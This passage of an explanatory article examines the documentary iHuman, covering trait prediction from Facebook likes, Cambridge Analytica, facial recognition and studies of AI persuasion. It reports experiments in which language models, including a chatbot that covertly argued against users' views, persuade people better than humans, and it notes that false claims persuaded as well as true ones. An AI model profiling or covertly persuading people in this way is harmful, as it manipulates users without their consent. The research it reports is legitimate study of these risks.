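# Surveillance, psychological targeting and social control in the documentary iHuman

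## The film, and how traits are predicted from Facebook likes

*iHuman* is a 2019 documentary about artificial intelligence (AI) and the power that comes with controlling it. Norwegian filmmaker Tonje Hessen Schei directed the film, which premiered on 23 November 2019 at IDFA, the international documentary festival in Amsterdam. The festival's page, IDFA's *iHuman*, lists the running time as 99 minutes. The synopsis in the British Council's *iHuman* entry describes the film as a "political thriller" about AI, power and social control.

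The film's three main figures are researchers. Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist whose laboratories developed LSTM, a kind of neural network that phones came to use for speech recognition and translation. Ilya Sutskever was then chief scientist of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Michal Kosinski is a psychologist who studies what can be inferred about people from their data, and much of the film's case about prediction rests on his work. Schei also interviewed the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technology journalist Kara Swisher and the human rights lawyer Philip Alston, among others.

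In *CPH:DOX. iHuman*, a Business Doc Europe interview from the film's 2020 festival run, Schei said she had spent nearly five years inside the AI industry. She wanted viewers to ask how AI is changing people and who writes the code. She saw great promise for AI in medicine but thought its harms far outweighed its benefits because, she said without giving figures, most of the money in AI goes into "spying, brainwashing and killing".

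The film's argument starts with the traces people leave online and the private traits that algorithms infer from them. It then moves to political messages tailored to those traits, faces as another source of information, and the databases of police and security agencies. It ends with China, where the state has combined many of these tools. Passages about superhuman AI, lost jobs and autonomous weapons interrupt this argument. The transcript that Piroddi published as *iHuman (2019)* is unofficial and does not name the speakers, though the context often makes clear who is talking.

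### From likes to traits

One such passage is clearly Kosinski's, because the speaker later says that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica linked its models to his work. He has studied Facebook likes, language, credit card records, browsing histories and search records. Each time, he says, he could "accurately predict future behavior" and reveal intimate traits when he had enough data. The records that people leave by using digital services make up their digital footprint.

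The best-known evidence for the claim concerns likes, the clicks Facebook users make to show approval of a page, photo or brand. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 volunteers in the United States. The volunteers had supplied their profiles, likes and psychological test scores through a Facebook application named myPersonality.

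The researchers first built a table with one row for each user and one column for each of 55,814 likes. A cell held 1 if the user had that like and 0 if not. The average user had 170 likes, so about 99.7% of the cells held 0.

A table this wide and mostly empty is poorly suited to statistical modelling, so the researchers shrank it by singular value decomposition, a standard method of linear algebra. The method rewrites a table M as a product of three matrices, M = UΣVᵀ, and ranks the patterns in the table by how much of it each one accounts for. The researchers kept the 100 strongest patterns, called components, so each user was represented by 100 numbers instead of 55,814 zeros and ones. A component is a weighted mixture of likes that tend to occur together, and nobody chooses its meaning in advance. The researchers kept only 30 components for sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation,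 where fewer users had supplied information.

The third step was regression. For a numerical attribute such as age, the model has the form

predicted age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where the Cs are a user's scores on the components and the βs are weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real ages. For yes-or-no attributes the researchers used logistic regression, which turns the same kind of sum into a probability. They checked the models by ten-fold cross-validation: split the users into ten parts, fit the model on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until every part has had its turn. A model that had merely memorised its users would fail this test.

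However, cross-validation tests a model on new people, not on later dates. The volunteers had already reported the attributes in the study, or the researchers could see them in the volunteers' profiles. The paper is therefore evidence about predicting traits, but it doesn't test whether likes predict what the film calls "future behavior".

The correct answers used to train and test the model came from several sources. For personality, 54,373 volunteers took a 20-question test of the Big Five, psychology's standard five traits: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (organisation, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (empathy, cooperativeness) and neuroticism (emotional instability). The researchers judged ethnic origin by looking at profile pictures. They took sexual orientation from the profile field "Interested in", and so labelled 4.3% of the men and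 2.4% of the women homosexual. This matters for the film's warning about exposure because the model was trained and tested only on people who had put their orientation on Facebook. The researchers could not check it on men who were hiding theirs, and they counted a gay man who listed an interest in women as heterosexual.

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the predictions had to rely on popular likes such as Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*, each of which carries a little information. Some likes predicted a trait for no evident reason, such as curly fries, which was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

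Even a single like gave predictions better than chance when Kosinski and colleagues fed the model random subsets of likes from 500 users who had at least 300 each. Each further like added less than the one before. The film also includes a forecast that each person would generate 62 gigabytes of data a day in 2025, but personal traces of the kind Kosinski studied are a tiny part of such a figure. In 2018 the market research firm IDC predicted that the world would create, capture or copy 175 trillion gigabytes in 2025, which works out at 62 gigabytes a day for each of the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. That total includes video, business systems, sensor readings and repeated copies of the same files, whereas 170 likes fit into about 340 bytes.

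### What the numbers mean for one person

Kosinski and colleagues reported how well their model predicted yes-or-no attributes as an area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.95 for telling African American from white users and 0.93 for telling men from women. It scored 0.88 for gay and heterosexual men, 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans, 0.82 for Christians and Muslims, and 0.75 for lesbian and heterosexual women. Scores for relationship status and the use of alcohol, drugs and cigarettes were between 0.65 and 0.73. The lowest score was 0.60, for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

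According to the paper's abstract, the model tells homosexual from heterosexual men "in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of one gay man and one heterosexual man, and the model is right if it correctly identifies which is which. The figure is easy to mistake for the percentage of individual men the model labels correctly.

Outside a study, an advertiser or a police officer has one man's score rather than such a pair, and must decide how high a score must be to infer the trait. The number of mistakes then depends on that cut-off and on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait, which also matters in Kosinski's later work on faces. Even a useless model can have high accuracy in the everyday sense. In this sample, a program that called every man heterosexual would be right 95.7% of the time, and its AUC would be 0.5.

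For numerical attributes, the researchers reported a correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely the predicted scores follow the measured ones, with 0 meaning no relation. Age had the highest correlation, at 0.75. Openness reached 0.43, extraversion 0.40 and intelligence 0.39, while the other three personality traits and satisfaction with life fell between 0.17 and 0.30.

A worked example shows what 0.43 amounts to. The square of r is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, and 0.43² is about 0.18. Likes therefore explain about 18% of the differences between people in measured openness and leave 82% unexplained. Suppose also that both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and that the task is only to say whether a person is above or below average. The chance of being right is then

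½ + arcsin(r)/π

which for r = 0.43 is about 64%. A coin toss gives 50%. At r = 0.17, the figure for life satisfaction, the chance is 55%.

Kosinski and colleagues reply that a questionnaire is itself an imperfect measure. When the same people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so a prediction at 0.43 is nearly as good a guide to someone's score as an earlier sitting of the same test. The point is fair, and it suggests that likes track real openness better than 0.43 implies. The usual statistical correction for a noisy test, dividing by the square root of 0.50, raises the correlation to about 0.61. But the comparison looks so favourable partly because the test was short, with 20 questions for five traits. For the other four traits, the model's correlations were only about half as high as those between two sittings of the questionnaire.

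### Against friends and spouses

A second study, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), made a stronger impression on the public. It compared predictions from likes with the judgments of people who knew the user. The 86,220 volunteers had answered a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from likes correlated with the volunteers' questionnaire scores at 0.56, while their Facebook friends' judgments correlated at 0.49.

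According to the University of Cambridge, where Youyou worked, the computer needed 10 likes to judge someone's personality better than a work colleague could, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes.

The comparison somewhat favored the computer. As Quartz's *Facebook data know you better than your own mother* pointed out, friends and relatives answered only 10 questions about the user, while the user answered 100, and a shorter questionnaire gives a cruder judgment. The computer had also learned from the answers of many thousands of other users, which gave it practice at predicting questionnaire results that the friends and relatives lacked.

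The researchers also tested the computer's judgments against outcomes beyond the questionnaire. They predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' judgments did, and predicted some outcomes better than the users' own ratings of their personality. This is the best support in Kosinski's early work for the idea that such profiles relate to what people do. The main result is still the correlation of r = 0.56 with the questionnaire, which places a person on the correct side of the average about 69% of the time, compared with 66% for friends' judgments.

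### Later studies of online behaviour

Other teams have since predicted traits from different platforms and kinds of data, and their results are closer to those of the 2013 paper than the 2015 one. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018) pooled the results of the available studies in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, about as high as psychologists generally expect any behaviour to correlate with personality. Predictions improved when researchers combined several kinds of digital footprint and added demographic data such as age.

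*Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) did the same for Facebook alone and found an average of 0.33. It concluded that current predictions "cannot be made on individual level", but that better data and methods might change this.

Some reported accuracies are far higher. Panfilova and Turdakov (2024), in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, cite a neural network that was about 90% accurate for each of the Big Five traits. Such figures need careful interpretation because they depend on how the researchers divide people into those who "have" a trait and those who do not. In one widely used set of Facebook posts, 176 of the 250 users with a label for openness count as open, so a program that labelled everyone open would be right about 70% of the time. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues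 (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, reviewed yes-or-no predictions from text and found that studies with exceptionally high results usually did not give separate figures for people with and without the trait. They took about 60% as the representative accuracy before language models.

### Language models as readers

Newer work gives what people write or say to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kosinski needed tens of thousands of completed questionnaires to fit his weights, whereas a language model can guess "zero-shot", with no training examples for the task, so anyone with a few pages of a person's writing can ask for a personality profile.

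Language models' guesses were at first no better than those from likes. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read Facebook posts and reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small open models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. They found no combination of model and instructions that was reliable throughout, and none that beat the best older systems. They also describe an experiment with 155 Czech participants in which partners and outside raters consistently judged personality better than GPT-4 did, the reverse of the 2015 result with likes.

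*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini and models from Meta and DeepSeek on transcripts of 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The best correlation for any of the five traits was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and the best for a single questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". GPT returned nearly the same scores when the researchers ran it again. A model can therefore score a person very consistently and still be mostly wrong, and a user who sees the same result repeatedly may trust it too much.

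The table applies the arithmetic from the openness example to the main results.

| Study | Basis of the judgment | r | Variation explained | Right side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski and colleagues | Likes, openness only | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Youyou and colleagues | Likes | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| Youyou and colleagues | Friends' opinions | 0.49 | 24% | 66% |
| Marengo and Montag | Facebook data, average of studies | 0.33 | 11% | 61% |
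| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews, best trait | 0.25 | 6% | 58% |

These tests used models that were small or are now old, and the most favourable result is also one of the most recent. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models score people's personalities from recordings of their spontaneous thoughts and from daily video diaries. The scores agreed with participants' self-ratings at least as well as established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by people who know the person. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best. The scores also correlated with daily behaviour and mental health.

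The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* notes that the sample was small, just over 160 people. The study had no friends or relatives judge these participants, so its comparison with friends and family used benchmarks from elsewhere. The material probably matters as much as the model. People who think aloud or keep a diary show more of themselves than people who answer an interviewer's set questions, and Zhu's questionnaire had only two items for each trait.

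Chatbots can also infer personality by asking users questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) varied the instructions to a chatbot based on GPT-4. Di Cursi and colleagues report that correlations averaged about 0.44 to 0.45 when the chatbot was told to assess the user's personality, and were lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

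Most people use these systems for ordinary assistance. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) studied this use by collecting 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three classes on each trait. It beat guessing in many cases but not all. The largest gain they highlight is a relative improvement of 44% for extraversion, from chats about relationships and personal reflection. From a baseline of one in three, that would mean being right 48% of the time. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, gives a top accuracy of 61% and reports that longer histories gave better predictions. A current model might well do better than RoBERTa with the same chats.

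### Where "accurately" fits

The film's word fits gender and ethnic origin, and to a lesser degree age. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviewed 327 studies and found that predictions of gender often reach 80% accuracy or more. Far fewer of the studies dealt with more intimate attributes, with 33 on political orientation and seven on sexual orientation, compared with 241 on gender. The 2013 results support calling likes a strong signal of party and of men's sexual orientation, but they do not justify confidence about any one man. For personality, the trait that matters most to the film's account of political manipulation, "somewhat better than chance" is more accurate for likes and for most of the work on text, with Wright's diaries as the promising exception.

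Weak predictions can still be useful for targeting large groups. Suppose an advertiser has predictions of extraversion with r = 0.33 and picks the 10% of users with the highest predicted scores. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the group will average about 0.58 standard deviations above the population mean in extraversion, or near the 72nd percentile. About a quarter of the group will still be less extraverted than average. The advertiser wastes a little money on those people, but an employer or a police force that treated the same predictions as facts about individuals would be wronging them.

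## Cambridge Analytica and psychological targeting of voters

Cambridge Analytica is the film's main example of how a campaign can use predicted traits. It was the public brand of SCL, a British group of companies that sold campaign services, and it worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The film introduces the story with shots of a crowd chanting for Brexit. A speaker then says that a computer can identify which political message "would be particularly convincing for you". This is psychographic targeting, which means choosing or wording a message to suit the recipient's inferred personality.

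Much of this account comes from news clips and Cambridge Analytica's own sales talk. In the clips, reporters say that the firm secretly harvested the data of 50 million Facebook users and claimed it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, says its algorithms profiled people in order "to exploit mental vulnerabilities". Kosinski adds that it was one of hundreds of companies using such methods on voters. Nobody in Piroddi's transcript gives a figure for how many voters these methods swayed.

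### From a quiz to the voter file

The most detailed official account of the data is a letter that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), the UK's data protection regulator, sent to Parliament on 2 October 2020. ICO investigators had seized computers and servers holding 700 terabytes of material and used it to reconstruct what the firm had done.

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook quiz app called thisisyourdigitallife, which about 300,000 people used. The app collected their quiz answers and likes, as well as data on any Facebook friends who had not blocked such sharing in their privacy settings. Facebook later estimated that the app had gathered data on up to 87 million people, or about 290 per user. The film's figure of 50 million came from the first news reports and was too low.

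Kogan used quiz-takers' answers and likes to build a model that predicted personality, then applied it to their friends, for whom he had likes but no answers. Facebook restricted apps' access to friends' data in April 2014 and turned down Kogan's request for an exception, but it gave existing apps a grace period. In June 2014 Kogan's company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to supply SCL. The first four batches covered 2.1 million American voters, and the total eventually reached about 30 million.

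SCL matched these people by name, date of birth and location to a larger database it already held, which combined voter registration files with consumer data from commercial brokers. A matched record could show someone's name, address, age, voting frequency, likely party and predicted personality. The firm then ran further models to score people on partisanship and other criteria, using likes such as "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association". It used the scores to find groups of similar people whom a campaign could target with advertisements.

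The evidence is weakest on how campaigns used the data. The regulator suspected that they had used some of it, including in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which of Kogan's data went into any specific part of a campaign.

### What the profiles were worth

SCL advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration, and a data inventory from September 2015 supports that view. Someone who appeared in all the main files on individuals would have had about 4,100 data points, but most people did not. Three thousand of those points came from one consumer file covering 100 million people. The personality inventories held ten data points per person, for 30 million people, or 13% of the adults SCL advertised. The firm could extend its predictions to other people in the database, but it had no Facebook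 likes from Kogan for them.

The methods were ordinary too. SCL's analysts mostly downloaded free, widely used software libraries and tried different models to see which predicted best. The models had some success with the people whose data was used to train them, but the ICO concluded that accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

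Kogan was blunter, saying in 2018 that the scores he gave SCL were six times more likely to be wrong about all five of a person's traits than right about all five. Getting all five right is hard even when each prediction is better than a guess. If errors on the five traits are independent, his ratio means that each prediction was right about 41% of the time. That would be worse than a coin toss for a choice between high and low, so Kogan presumably used finer categories. With three equal categories, guessing would be right 33% of the time, so his figure is compatible with weak but real predictions, much like those of the academic studies. He also had a reason to play down the data, since the scandal had made him a target of public anger.

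The film's cut from Brexit crowds to Cambridge Analytica suggests a connection that the ICO did not find. Kogan's data for SCL concerned American voters, so the regulator concluded that nobody could have used it in the referendum. SCL made initial enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP) and analysed some of the party's membership records for the campaign group Leave.EU, but did no further work. The claim of a connection has persisted in academic writing. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), for example, states that Cambridge Analytica was involved in the official Vote Leave campaign. One likely source of confusion is AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that worked closely with SCL and also placed Facebook advertisements for Vote Leave. The ICO found that AggregateIQ built the audiences for those advertisements from the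 campaign's own data, using Facebook's standard tools.

Critics of the firm can fairly object that the letter was limited in scope. The ICO enforces data protection law and did not measure whether any advertisement changed a vote. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed, some seized devices were encrypted or damaged, and the ICO passed questions about Russia to the National Crime Agency. The findings about software and data are fairly secure because they rest on files that investigators examined. The failure to trace Kogan's data to particular advertisements is much weaker evidence that no campaign used it.

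### How much came from Kosinski

Kosinski says in the film that after Cambridge Analytica linked its models to his work, journalists asked him how he felt about electing Trump and supporting Brexit. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?* cites press and academic accounts that give a pivotal role to Cambridge University's Psychometrics Centre, where Kosinski had worked on the myPersonality app.

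Kogan's method was similar to Kosinski's, but Kosinski had published his in 2013 and anyone with standard statistical tools could copy it. The ICO traced SCL's data to Kogan's app and wrote that his approach seemed to build on his own earlier research with likes. Kosinski told the Swiss magazine *Das Magazin* in 2016 that Kogan had approached him two years earlier on behalf of a company that wanted access to his data, and that he broke off contact after learning it was SCL. On this evidence, SCL borrowed an idea that Kosinski had helped to make famous but did not get its data from him.

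### Matching advertisements to personality

Even an accurate psychological profile helps a campaign only if people respond better to messages that fit it. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known field test of whether they do. Kosinski warns about such manipulation in the film, and he helped produce the main evidence that it works.

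Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers targeted users by their likes instead. They used the myPersonality database to find likes that were especially common among extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", or introverts, such as "Stargate". They then wrote two sets of advertisements for a beauty retailer, one for extraverts and one for introverts, and showed both sets to both audiences. The campaign reached 3.1 million women and produced 390 purchases.

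| Advertisement | Purchases per 100,000 people, matching audience | Purchases per 100,000 people, other audience |
|---|---|---|
| For introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| For extraverts | 14.4 | 8.1 |

Matching raised the odds of a purchase by 54%, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 50% more purchases. That was about five extra purchases for every 100,000 people reached. Matching had no effect on clicks. In a second experiment, with a crossword app, it raised the odds of installing the app by 31%, mainly because of people low in openness. Both experiments compared a matching message with a deliberately mismatched one, which exaggerates the method's benefit because a sensible advertiser wouldn't choose a mismatched message. The third experiment made a more realistic comparison with a game company's standard advertisement, and tailoring raised the odds of installation by 15%.

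Gordon, Johnson and Eckles (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected to the design. In a proper randomised experiment, chance alone decides who sees which message. But Facebook chooses who sees an advertisement within the audience the advertiser picks, and favours users who seem likely to respond. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that in such tests each advertisement may reach a different mix of people, so a difference in sales may come from the mix rather than the message. In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues accepted that such algorithms can distort field studies but argued that they were highly unlikely to explain these results. Each advertisement did better with its intended audience, which supports their argument, since neither a generally better advertisement nor a keener audience would produce that pattern.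 Facebook's delivery could still have differed among the four combinations, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Selling make-up is also easier than changing a vote. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which ordinary campaign advertisements moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so targeting has to improve on a small effect.

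Tappin and colleagues measured how much targeting could increase the persuasive effect of political advertisements in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They tested advertisements on one group of Americans, used machine learning to work out which advertisement suited which kind of person, and then tried the resulting strategy on new people. When all the messages concerned the same policy, the persuasive effect of targeting exceeded that of the alternative strategies by an average of 70% or more. This advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies tested. Targeting by more than one characteristic brought no detectable further gain, so a campaign could get the benefit without thousands of data points on each voter.

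A rough calculation shows why even small gains interest campaigns. If an untargeted advertisement changes 0.7% of votes and targeting makes it 70% more effective, a campaign that reaches a million voters gains about 5,000 more votes by targeting them. Trump's victory in 2016 rested on a combined margin of about 78,000 votes in three states. The calculation relies on a shaky average and assumes that a gain measured on policy opinions carries over to votes, so it illustrates scale but does not estimate what Cambridge Analytica achieved.

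Simchon and colleagues found in experiments that political advertisements persuaded people better when tailored to their personalities, and that AI could write such advertisements automatically. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports the same advantage for personalised messages written by ChatGPT, in studies of 1,788 people that covered other topics as well as politics. Warnings may offer little protection. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added warning pop-ups to political advertisements tailored to personality, and these were still more persuasive than untailored ones.

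A campaign must also infer each voter's personality first, and errors remove most of the gain. Suppose there are two messages, and the right one for a person is better than the wrong one by g. If the campaign picks correctly with probability p, its average advantage over choosing at random is (p − ½)g. Perfect knowledge would give an advantage of 0.5g. Facebook data put people on the correct side of the average about 61% of the time, which gives 0.11g, or 22% of the possible benefit.

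### Chatbots that argue

The film was made before campaigns could use chatbots to persuade voters. Researchers have since measured separately how much more persuasive an AI system is when it has information about its listener and when it holds a conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. In some conversations, the model knew the person's existing opinion and the reasons for it. In others, the model was trained on further details such as age, gender and party. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no single method added more than one point. By comparison, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a written message from the same model.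 The personal data did not include Big Five scores, so the experiment tested tailoring in general rather than Cambridge Analytica's version of it.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in an experiment with 900 participants. GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponents in online debates and, excluding ties, was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time. The estimate of 0.43 points is the better guide to the effect of personal data alone, because this experiment was smaller and its 64% figure also reflects the difference between a machine and a human debater.

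The same large study points to information as a different source of persuasive power. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, while some instructions drawn from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in moral terms, worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive. Conversations with the most information tended to persuade most, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

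In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with human experts. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It also raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as canvassers did. The advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The researchers also found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

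When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

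All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a voter can ignore a political chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the hidden manipulation feared in the film. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that, in ordinary use, quietly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

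Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared in real politics at all. The stealth experiment fits that view, but small effects are hard to detect in an election, and campaigns have only recently begun to use AI for text conversations with voters.

### Feeds and echo chambers

The film also claims that Facebook itself can influence voters, without an outside consultancy. One speaker says that a slight change to the "Facebook engine" can move the opinions "and hence, the votes of millions of people". Others argue that feeds polarise society by showing people more of what they already like and locking them into echo chambers.

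The closest support for the claim about votes concerns turnout. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed some 60 million users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who said they had voted. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond and colleagues estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 additional votes. A small change to a website can therefore affect many people. A reminder gets people to the polls without changing whom they support, but a platform could still help one party by showing it only to that party's voters.

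Opinions proved harder to change in experiments that academics ran with Meta, Facebook's owner, around the 2020 US election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but after three months their polarisation and political attitudes had not changed significantly.

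Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber idea more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). About half of what the typical user saw came from politically like-minded people, pages and groups, so the film is right that such content is common. They cut this content by about a third for more than 23,000 users and three months later found no measurable effect on how extreme the users' views were or how they felt about the other party.

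These results do not rule out that Facebook polarised people over a decade. The study lasted only three months, and the feeds of people outside it stayed the same. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against untrustworthy news during the election period, so the ranked feed in the comparison was not its usual one.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found that changing the feed can affect political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users during the 2024 campaign. After ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt about two points colder. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues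 found that switching users from a chronological feed to the ranked feed for seven weeks made their opinions on some issues more conservative. Switching other users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly because they kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. Neither switch significantly affected partisan hostility. Ranking can thus influence opinions, as the film says, but the effect depends on the platform and what it promotes, and nobody has shown that a slight adjustment moves millions of votes.

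### Fines and settlements

The authorities punished the misuse of data without needing proof that it had changed an election. SCL Elections was fined £18,000 for ignoring an order from the ICO, and its director Alexander Nix accepted a seven-year ban from running companies. Facebook paid the ICO £500,000. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information.

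Shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders of the company, arguing that their failure to protect users' privacy had cost it billions. The two sides settled in July 2025, soon after the trial began, and in April 2026 a court approved the $190 million settlement.

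## Facial recognition: identifying people and guessing their traits

*iHuman* turns from likes to photographs when Kosinski observes that images make up a large share of people's digital footprints. The film then discusses two techniques without clearly distinguishing them. Face identification compares an image of someone's face with a database of known faces to find out who they are. Trait inference guesses a characteristic, such as a political view, from the image itself. The same software can do both, but identification is an established police tool, while trait inference depends on correlations that researchers still dispute.

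### How identification works

The software first finds the face in an image and crops the picture around it. A neural network then turns the crop into a list of numbers called a face descriptor. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation*, used a network called VGGFace2, which its developers had trained on 3.3 million photographs of 9,131 people. Training made the network produce similar lists for different photographs of one person, whatever the lighting or expression, and different lists for different people. The individual numbers have no simple meaning, since one number may combine skin tone, face width and eye colour.

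To identify a stranger, the system compares the new descriptor with those in the database and scores the similarity of each pair. It reports a match if the score passes a threshold set by the operator. A high threshold makes false matches rarer, but the system misses more people who are in the database. False matches also become more common as the database grows. If any two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance of passing as the same person, a search of 10 million faces will produce ten false matches on average.

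British police have faced this trade-off. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the algorithm that police used to search custody photographs. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce this bias, then lowered it again after forces complained. The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

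### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In the film, Kosinski shows average outlines of gay and straight faces and says that algorithms can reveal political views, sexual orientation or intelligence from a picture. He calls this "terrible news" for gay people everywhere. His evidence comes from Wang and Kosinski (2018), *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*. They took 35,326 photographs of white Americans from a dating website and inferred each person's orientation from the gender of the partner they sought. They used an earlier version of VGGFace2 to turn the photographs into descriptors, then predicted orientation from these with a logistic regression, much as Kosinski had done with likes.

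In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) repeated the work with 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. The table gives both sets of results as AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Judge | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski, five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human judges in the same study | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Leuner, one photograph | 0.68 | 0.77 |
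| Leuner, three photographs | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Wang and Kosinski also argued that gay men had more feminine faces and lesbians more masculine ones, and that this fitted a theory tracing sexual orientation to hormones in the womb. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered the simpler explanation that the model was using grooming, glasses and camera angle. Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell worked on AI at Google, and Todorov is a psychologist who studies first impressions of faces.

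Critics of Wang and Kosinski's model surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians, that gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, and that young straight men were more likely to have beards. Answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a woman wore eyeshadow or worked outdoors, picked out the lesbian in a pair of women 70% of the time. Wang and Kosinski's model was right 71% of the time from a photograph. The critics also suggested that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which makes the jaw look larger, and straight women from above, so a difference in camera angle could be mistaken for a difference in bone structure.

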